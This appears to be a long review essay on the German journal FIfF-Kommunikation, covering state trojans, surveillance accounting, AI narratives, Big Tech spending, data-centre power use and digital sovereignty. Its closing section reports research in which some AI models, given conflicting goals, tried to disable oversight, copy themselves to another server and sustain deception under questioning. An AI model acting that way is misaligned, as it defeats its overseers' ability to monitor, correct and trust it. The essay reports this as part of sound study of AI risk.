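The security argument against the state trojan applies however well parliament writes the law. To install a trojan remotely, the state needs a flaw in the device's software, preferably one that the manufacturer doesn't know about. If the authorities report the flaw, the manufacturer repairs it and the trojan stops working. The state therefore has a reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed to criminals who find it. Authorities that buy flaws also put money into a black market whose other customers are criminals.

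Heinrich and Hügel's example is WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals and the German railways in 2017. It used an exploit from the stockpile of the US National Security Agency. Heinrich and Hügel don't mention that Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so some of the blame belongs to those who had not installed it. But the agency had kept the flaw secret for years, so Microsoft could not patch it sooner.

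A software flaw that police keep open to use a state trojan against one suspect endangers every user of that software. Supporters can point out that police use trojans rarely, in fewer than a hundred criminal investigations in 2023. This is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, but it does little to reduce the risk from unpatched flaws.

The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had proposed a compromise. A secretariat would coordinate decisions on whether to keep or disclose each flaw, and parliament would supervise it. Heinrich and Hügel called it naive to expect an intelligence service to buy a flaw and then publish it because an independent panel said so. Their objection is fair for flaws that the authorities buy, but less so for those they find themselves.

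In June 2021 the Constitutional Court took a position close to the compromise. In a case about Baden-Württemberg's police law, it held that the state has a duty to protect people's devices from attacks through unknown flaws. Authorities must weigh the danger before they keep a flaw open, but they don't have to report every flaw immediately. The Court recognized the conflict the campaigners had raised but dismissed the complaint as inadmissible.

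On 24 June 2025, the Court ruled on two complaints about the powers themselves, both from the civil-rights group Digitalcourage. It upheld North Rhine-Westphalia's rules on source interception to prevent terrorist offences. In criminal investigations, it struck down source interception for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found the rules on online searches unconstitutional, but only because parliament had not named the secrecy of telecommunications among the rights it was restricting. Those rules stay in force until parliament corrects them.

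The Court also held that source interception interferes with both the right to secure computer systems and the secrecy of communications. This supports Heinrich and Hügel's view that this narrower power also affects the whole device. In 2018 they had predicted, roughly correctly, that the judges would not stop state trojans but would again show legislators the limits.

### Adding the powers together

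The December 2019 issue is about the overall surveillance account (*Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*), a way to test all surveillance laws together, whereas complaints like these test one law at a time.

The idea comes from the Constitutional Court's ruling of 2 March 2010 on data retention, the duty of phone and internet companies to store everybody's connection data in case the police need them later. The court struck down the German law but did not forbid such storage altogether. It added that the state must not record everything citizens do with their freedom, and that legislators planning new data collections had to consider those that already existed. Alexander Roßnagel, a law professor on FIfF's advisory board, concluded that every new power needs one test of whether it is proportionate in itself and a second of whether the total burden on citizens still is. He named the second test the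 overall surveillance account in a law journal that same year, so neither the idea nor the name comes from *FIfF-Kommunikation*.

Dagmar Boedicker, who edited the focus section of FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2019, estimated that 50 to 80 laws allowed surveillance by German authorities. The most developed method for adding them up came from a doctoral thesis by Tobias Starnecker, which several articles discuss. It has three parts:

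1. **The burden:** which authority may watch whom, whether it needs a suspicion, and how often it uses the power.
2. **The protection:** safeguards such as separate databases and restricted access.
3. **The remaining freedom:** a judgement on how much room citizens and society still have.

Data that companies hold also count if the state can demand them. The last step is a judgement, and Starnecker wanted sociological studies to inform it. Nobody proposed to calculate a total, despite the name "overall surveillance account".

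The contributors disagreed about who should make that judgement. Boedicker suggested a research institution with lawyers, computer scientists, criminologists and social scientists. Frank Herrmann, a former member of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament for the Pirate Party, preferred a parliamentary committee that would also consult campaign groups. He didn't trust governments with the job, and cited the federal government's reply to a question from the Greens in 2019. They had asked what it was doing to prevent total surveillance, and it replied, without giving evidence, that the legal order and administrative practice already guaranteed this.

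Even the list of laws is hard to draw up. David Leeuwestein, who had maintained Digitalcourage's collection for a year, included copyright filters on internet platforms alongside state trojans and police databases. A list that treats these alike is a poor measure of how closely the state watches people, even if all the laws on it are bad.

### Three powers at one demonstration

Angelika Adensamer, a lawyer and criminologist at the Vienna digital-rights group epicenter.works, contributed examples from Austria. In 2019 the police were testing 76 drones, partly to film demonstrations. They also planned to use software that compares a suspect's face with one to five million police records. Since September 2019, everyone who buys a SIM card has had to register their identity.

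Each of these measures is defensible. A drone helps the police manage a large crowd, the software saves officers from leafing through photographs, and the register makes it harder for criminals to use anonymous phones. Each also seems limited, since the drone's film contains no names, the software needs a picture to start from, and the register doesn't reveal where anybody was.

Suppose somebody goes to a demonstration against the government. The drone films their face, and the software can find a name if the police have a picture on file. The phone company's location data can show which phones were nearby, and the register connects those phones to people. Together these come close to an attendance list, though parliament never voted for one. Boedicker quotes a 1983 passage in which the Constitutional Court said that people who expect the authorities to register them at a demonstration may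 decide not to go.

Adensamer treats the three powers separately, and Austrian rules did not simply allow this combination. The police meant to use the software on suspects, and they could obtain location data only under certain conditions. A fair surveillance account would count these rules as safeguards. It would also have to include how often the police use each power and whether people have begun to stay away. Only this information could show whether the total amount of surveillance is too high.

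The account should also include the benefits, for which Adensamer gives figures. Austria's system for checking air passengers' data covered 11.9 million people in its first eight months and produced 190,541 hits. Only 0.15 per cent of the hits, about 286, held up when checked. She explains this by the base rate. If hardly anyone in a large group is dangerous, even a fairly accurate test picks out mostly harmless people. The authorities can reply that the hits are only a first filter and that officers check them before acting. This defence is reasonable if the check is quick and leaves no record, but each false hit still means that officers looked more closely at an innocent traveller.

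### Doubts from the contributors

Felix Bieker and Benjamin Bremert, who worked for Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, criticized the account in the same issue. They asked whether parliament should repeal the oldest or the newest law once the total level of surveillance is too high. They also feared that the account would make existing surveillance look acceptable, because a court that warns legislators not to cross a line implies that they haven't crossed it yet. They preferred to make legislators assess the risks of each surveillance bill, including its interaction with existing laws, while drafting it.

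Jörg Pohle, a researcher at a Berlin internet institute, replied that such an assessment would face the same measurement problems. He also pointed out that a parliament that wants a new power has an incentive to calculate the total as low as possible. His alternative starts from freedom and would require legislators to describe, for each basic right, where people can still exercise it unobserved. The limit would be reached when the only examples left are absurd, such as people whose movements nobody tracks because they have no phone reception.

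Pohle's scheme is the best idea in the issue. Under it, the state makes a specific claim that a single counterexample can refute, whereas critics of the surveillance account have to prove that a large and vague total is too large. The scheme doesn't settle how much freedom is enough, but it makes politicians answer that question in public.

### The government's account

By Herrmann's count, members of German parliaments called for an overall account only three times between 2010 and 2019. The liberal FDP, which had made one of these attempts, tried again with a motion for an account "instead of further restrictions" on civil rights. The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on the motion in February 2021, according to its *Protokoll der 121. Sitzung* (2021). That December the FDP joined the federal government, and the coalition agreement promised an overall account. Despite his doubts,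 Bieker co-wrote a policy paper on how to introduce one, *Zur Einführung einer Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, with the idea's inventor, Roßnagel, and with Bile and other colleagues.

The government commissioned the account from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, but the result was incomplete. *Monitoring*, an article about it on the German technology news site heise online, is subtitled "A total invoice with open items". Roßnagel had told North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament years earlier that a central record of every use of these powers had to come first. Germany still has no such record, and a list of laws alone can't show how much surveillance takes place.

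Any account also goes out of date. According to heise online, unencrypted text messages have become rare, and storing internet addresses now affects almost everyone rather than only part of the population.

Nothing on record connects the government's decision with *FIfF-Kommunikation*. Pohle's article has had a modest effect, as researchers who work on measuring surveillance have cited it as a criticism of the surveillance account. The account has not stopped new proposals. The coalition that took office in May 2025 agreed to make providers store internet addresses for three months, a smaller version of the data retention that started the debate.

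## Issues on artificial intelligence and the technology companies

In March 2020, more than two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *FIfF-Kommunikation* devoted issue 1/2020 to "Künstliche Intelligenz als Wunderland" ("artificial intelligence as a wonderland"), the theme of FIfF's conference the previous autumn. The title fits most of the journal's later writing on AI, in which authors describe a useful technique surrounded by fairy tales and ask who gains when the public believes them.

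Rainer Rehak makes this case most fully in "AI Narrative Breakdown", an eleven-page article in issue 3/2025, *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden*. The article is in English and first appeared in June 2025 in the proceedings of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, so unlike most of the journal's articles it has been peer-reviewed. The editors were more relaxed about AI than Rehak. They had ChatGPT draw the issue's cover, prompting it for a picture about AI, work, education and peace in the style of Mondrian, and Hügel's editorial quotes Rehak's summary in a German translation by Google Translate.

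### The stories Rehak rejects

Rehak first complains that people use "AI" for almost anything digital, from statistics to robot dogs. He calls this usage "Zeitgeist AI" and cites a 2022 German report that found public authorities often described ordinary software as AI. He then goes through a dozen common stories about AI.

Half of them are about what the systems are. Rehak rejects the claim that AI acts and decides, because acting requires an intention of one's own, a picture of the situation and a conscious choice, whereas developers and operators set an AI system's goals. ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers built in randomness. He prefers "automated" to "autonomous" driving, since engineers use "autonomous" for machines that can vary how they reach a given goal. He also argues that AI cannot lie, because a liar has to know the truth. A language model calculates which word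 is likely to come next, and in Rehak's view it technically cannot take meaning into account. He accepts statistical prediction for the weather, which follows physical laws, but not for society, and cites police software whose crime forecasts sometimes came true in less than one per cent of cases. He calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. A chatbot will answer any question, but only a user who knows the subject can tell whether the answer is any good.

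The other stories are about politics, and Rehak's examples are better here. He disputes the idea that AI is neutral by pointing out that the designers of a taxi app record prices and drivers' ratings but not whether the drivers are happy, which a trade union would want to know. If police software took account of the money lost in each crime, it would mark the financial district as a danger zone. He also disputes the idea that AI can solve political problems without politics, arguing that software can optimise a city only after somebody has settled the political problem of how much parking is worth compared with the safety of cyclists.

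Rehak makes a similar argument about the climate. Governments have long known about deforestation and rising emissions, and more data will not make them act. AI can reduce the electricity a data centre needs for cooling, but cheaper cooling can make more data centres profitable, so total consumption may still rise. When companies promise to "democratise" AI, they mean giving customers access to it rather than letting citizens control it. He compares large models to nuclear power because only a few rich organisations can build and run them.

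He insists that managers, not AI, cut jobs. The studies he cites show that work changes gradually and that much of it becomes lower paid. Fear of mass unemployment helps employers keep wages low. The stories serve the companies that sell AI and the organisations that use it, because nobody has to answer for a decision attributed to "the AI".

### What the systems can do

Rehak's account of the technology was out of date before the journal printed it in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In July 2025, a version of Google's model Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and scored high enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the contest's graders checked them, as Google DeepMind reported in "Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially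 achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad" (July 2025).

Rehak described the output of language models as variations on a statistical average of their input texts. The Olympiad problems were new, so this description explains very little about how a model found the proofs. He also wrote that truth could not easily become a criterion for such systems, but developers now train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, which makes correctness a criterion. The same kind of model also writes software, so it is hard to maintain that every existing system works only in one narrow field.

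Two contributors to issue 4/2025, *Big Tech und drumherum*, were bolder than Rehak. Wolfgang Krieger, who spent much of his career developing AI systems, wrote that language models can neither calculate nor arrive at definite statements, and that companies could not yet consider using them. Jens Berger, editor of the news site NachDenkSeiten, thought that a great deal had to happen before companies entrusted them with core tasks such as accounting or product development.

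Google had already started using AI for development, one of the tasks Berger had named. Its head, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google sells AI, however, and is not a typical company.

Krieger also thought that the models' invented answers were inseparable from their strengths. Such answers are still common, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the problem to developers' tests, which may award a point for a guess but never for "I don't know". When OpenAI presented the paper, it compared two of its models on the same questions. One answered 75 per cent wrongly. The other declined to answer about half, got 26 per cent wrong, and was right almost as often as the first. Such a large difference suggests that developers can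 greatly reduce the problem.

None of this undermines Rehak's political arguments, because the better a system is at reaching a goal, the more it matters who chose the goal. His view of jobs has also held up so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. That is closer to the gradual change Rehak describes than to sudden mass unemployment, though a few years of data cannot rule out faster change later.

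### An arms race, or a race to innovate

The subtitle of the focus section in 4/2025 accuses the technology companies of "greed for power and money", and Hügel illustrated his editorial with a picture of "tech bros" that he credits to ChatGPT. Ben Bergleiter, who writes about technology and politics, provides some of the evidence on power. Elon Musk gave over 290 million dollars to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and then got a government post. Other company heads donated to the inauguration. Bergleiter thinks they acted partly out of opportunism and partly out of fear, since Trump had threatened his opponents. By his account, the president has at least as much power over the companies as they have over him.

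Companies that want subsidies used to promise progress, but according to Felix Behrens of the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, the main political argument is now the fear of falling behind other countries. In the same issue, Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter read 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and asked whether "arms race" is the right name for what these governments are doing.

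In an arms race, each state acts as a single unit, cares about security, builds weapons and gains what its opponent loses. Some of the papers fit this description. American texts stress leadership, and a Chinese one mentions AI weapons called "killer bees". But all three governments also want economic growth and prestige. They depend on foreign researchers and supply chains, and they mostly describe AI as a technology for the whole economy. Common standards can also benefit everybody. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", meaning that states compete and cooperate at the same time. They warn that talk of an arms race leads governments to put speed before safety and ethics, and makes it harder to agree on limits for autonomous weapons.

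This is good advice, but it rests on government papers from 2017 to 2021, which predate ChatGPT and the 2022 US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Strategy papers also show how a government wants to appear, which may differ from what it does. The three concede in a note that the American state and its industry have moved closer together since 2025. Their own term also keeps the word "race", and a government afraid of losing an innovation race may cut the same corners. Kreowski, who in issue 3/2025 still expected an arms race in military AI, could accept their argument for civilian AI without changing his mind about weapons.

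### The money

Berger calls American investment in AI an insane bet. He cites an estimate by *The Economist* that the big American technology companies would invest half a trillion dollars in AI in 2025 and three trillion in total by the end of 2028. By his figures, AI investment made up almost 92 per cent of American economic growth in 2025, and companies connected with AI had produced 80 per cent of the profit growth in the S&P 500, the main American share index, since late 2022. Krieger writes instead that 80 per cent of these companies' *profits* came from AI, a much larger claim and probably a misreading of a similar figure.

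Berger's best point is that much of the money circulates within the industry. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would invest 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Such sales are weak evidence of what customers outside the industry will pay.

Berger estimates that if the industry invests a trillion dollars a year and has to earn it back, it needs about 3.5 billion subscribers at 300 dollars each, nearly half of humanity. He thinks the companies are really hoping to sell AI to employers as a replacement for staff. At 100,000 dollars a job, employers would have to cut ten million jobs to cover the trillion dollars.

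The calculation gives a sense of scale, but it is too simple. Nobody has to earn back the cost of a data centre in the year it opens, and employers may buy AI to produce more instead of dismissing people. His comparison with Germany is also unfair, because he sets 18 billion euros of planned German spending on key industries against about four trillion dollars of American investment, most of it private.

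Berger concludes that the United States can only lose, because if AI works, people will lose their jobs and stop buying things, and if it fails, share prices will collapse, along with private pensions. But his comparison of today's chips to the Adler, a German steam locomotive of 1835 that better engines soon replaced, suggests another outcome. Investors who had put everything into the Adler would have lost their money, but the railway would have survived.

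The bubble he was certain about had not burst by December 2026, but he had not said when it would. His question of whether customers would ever pay enough was still open.

Behrens explains why the profits stay with so few companies. Nearly all AI services run on Nvidia's chips and on the clouds of Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Moving software from one cloud to another takes a lot of reprogramming, so customers rarely switch. AI could make switching much cheaper by doing this reprogramming. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. But customers who switched clouds this way would then depend on whoever supplies the AI.

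### The electricity

Behrens expects the world's data centres to use 1,389 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, almost three times the 487 he gives for 2023. The International Energy Agency put consumption at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (April 2026). It expects 1,000 in 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026). Behrens's forecast may be more than a third too high, but even the agency's forecast has consumption doubling in five years.

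Behrens argues that demand is growing faster than the supply of renewable electricity in the grids concerned, so fossil power stations run for longer. The companies base their promises of climate neutrality largely on paying for green electricity generated at other places and times, or on offsetting their emissions elsewhere. Google and Microsoft promote a stricter method, which matches consumption with clean supply hour by hour. Behrens objects that even this only changes which customer is credited with the green electricity. He is right if a company buys the output of an existing dam, but paying for a new plant does increase the supply.

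The companies have also turned to nuclear power. Microsoft has agreed to buy all the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the reactor will run for 20 more years. Behrens does not know why the companies accept the higher price of nuclear power. He suggests, while calling it speculation, that their own growth surprised them or that they would like to take over another centralised technology. He proposes that authorities require proof of renewable supply and battery storage before they license a data centre, and that they let grid operators reduce its power when electricity is short.

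This argument is just as strong if AI improves, because a data centre uses as much electricity to produce proofs as to produce nonsense. People may, however, be more willing to accept that electricity use when the output is proofs.

### Code that runs and that nobody understands

Sophia Robyn Merchant's report "The Blind leading the Learning", in FIfF-Kommunikation 1/2026, describes how people can use AI tools to produce programs they don't understand, a problem that grows as the tools improve. Merchant had used an AI tool to produce a program that worked but was nothing like what she had wanted. When she read the code, she had "very little idea of what was actually happening". She compared herself to Frankenstein, who could not explain what had brought his creature to life.

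One programmer's disappointment is weak evidence about the quality of the tools. Newer tools might have given her the program she wanted, though she might still not have understood it.

A computer can sometimes check code that nobody has read. Anthropic reported in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026) that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. But somebody first has to state exactly what the program should do. Nobody has done this for most programs, and a beginner who has never learned to read code would find it hard to do so. Merchant's worry about learning is therefore more convincing than her complaint about the result.

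### Doing without the big companies

In issue 2/2026, *Digitale Souveränität gegen Big Tech und Big Brother*, the editors turned from criticism to alternatives. Digital sovereignty means that states, companies and individuals decide for themselves how they run and use digital technology. To show what happens without it, the data protection specialist Thilo Weichert describes how staff of the International Criminal Court and their families could no longer pay with PayPal and other American services after the United States imposed sanctions on the court.

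Most of the proposals rely on open-source software, which anyone may inspect, change and replace. Lisa Seifert describes a set of open standards and programs for running a cloud without the American providers. Lea Beiermann presents criteria that public authorities can use to measure how dependent they are. Schleswig-Holstein and Munich report on their own plans. Oliver Radfelder, who teaches computing in Bremerhaven, is more sceptical about cloud computing. He thinks clouds often hide new dependencies behind layers of abstraction. He wants students to learn to build systems they can understand, which would also help people in Merchant's position.

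The editors also printed articles from both sides of a dispute. The Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, had criticized the Federal Office for Information Security for working with large American cloud companies. Miriam Seyffahrt argues the association's case. Claudia Plattner, the head of the federal office, warns that manufacturers can keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data. She wants to both promote innovation and strengthen sovereignty.

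These plans are hardest to apply to AI. Friederike Hildebrandt, who coordinates the environmental and digital network Bits & Bäume, wants digital sovereignty without generative AI because of the resources it consumes. Others might prefer models that anyone can download and run. By December 2026 the best of these were only some months behind the leading commercial ones, so Rehak was too pessimistic about access. But they were Chinese, and Europeans who used them still depended on a few foreign companies for the next version. Hildebrandt's solution avoids this dependence, but people who go without generative AI give up more as it becomes able to do more tasks.

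Hügel seems to have noticed the change. In his letter to members in 2/2026, he calls AI fascinating and useful in many areas, and expects it to transform software development. Drawing on the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, he still spends most of the letter on the danger that a few billionaires will use AI to undermine democracy, which is more urgent if AI's abilities are taken seriously.

### Losing control of advanced AI

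Contributors to the journal discuss the fear that people could lose control of very capable AI, but mostly reject it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a priority. Well-known researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Kreowski objected in FIfF-Kommunikation 3/2025 that the signatories did not explain how AI would come to plan on its own initiative and acquire the means of destruction. He suspected that such warnings were meant to distract from the real problems. Rehak expects neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by "an uncontrollable, thus evil super-intelligence". Krieger treats superintelligence as a sales promise. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter mention loss of control only as one of the risks that governments list.

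Kreowski is right that the statement contains no mechanism, but a single sentence could hardly explain one. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, had described several in the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023). In that account, a capable system can become dangerous by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without being evil. This is close to Rehak's own point about optimisation.

The suspicion of a distraction is more plausible for the company heads than for the campaigners. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic damage. Campaigners who only wanted a distraction would be unlikely to support such a law. OpenAI, whose head had signed the statement, opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

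Before either article appeared, there was also evidence on whether AI can plan harmful steps. Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers wanted something else. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, they report that some models tried to switch off their oversight or copy themselves to another server, and that OpenAI's o1 usually kept up the deception when questioned. The researchers had invented the situations and usually told the models to pursue their goal above everything else. These findings fall far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with Rehak's claim that AI cannot deceive strategically, unless one defines deception by what the deceiver consciously knows, and a person who believes a false answer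 is misled under any definition.

The journal's dismissiveness is odd given its history. FIfF grew out of the fear that automatic warning systems, without being conscious or evil, could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Bläsius and Siekmann were still writing about that danger in 2021.

Rehak wants people to keep considering how far complex systems can be controlled. His remedy is to hold the organisations that build and use them responsible, which works best when those organisations can control what they have built. A court can make a company pay for damage afterwards, but preventing the damage requires somebody who can stop the company.
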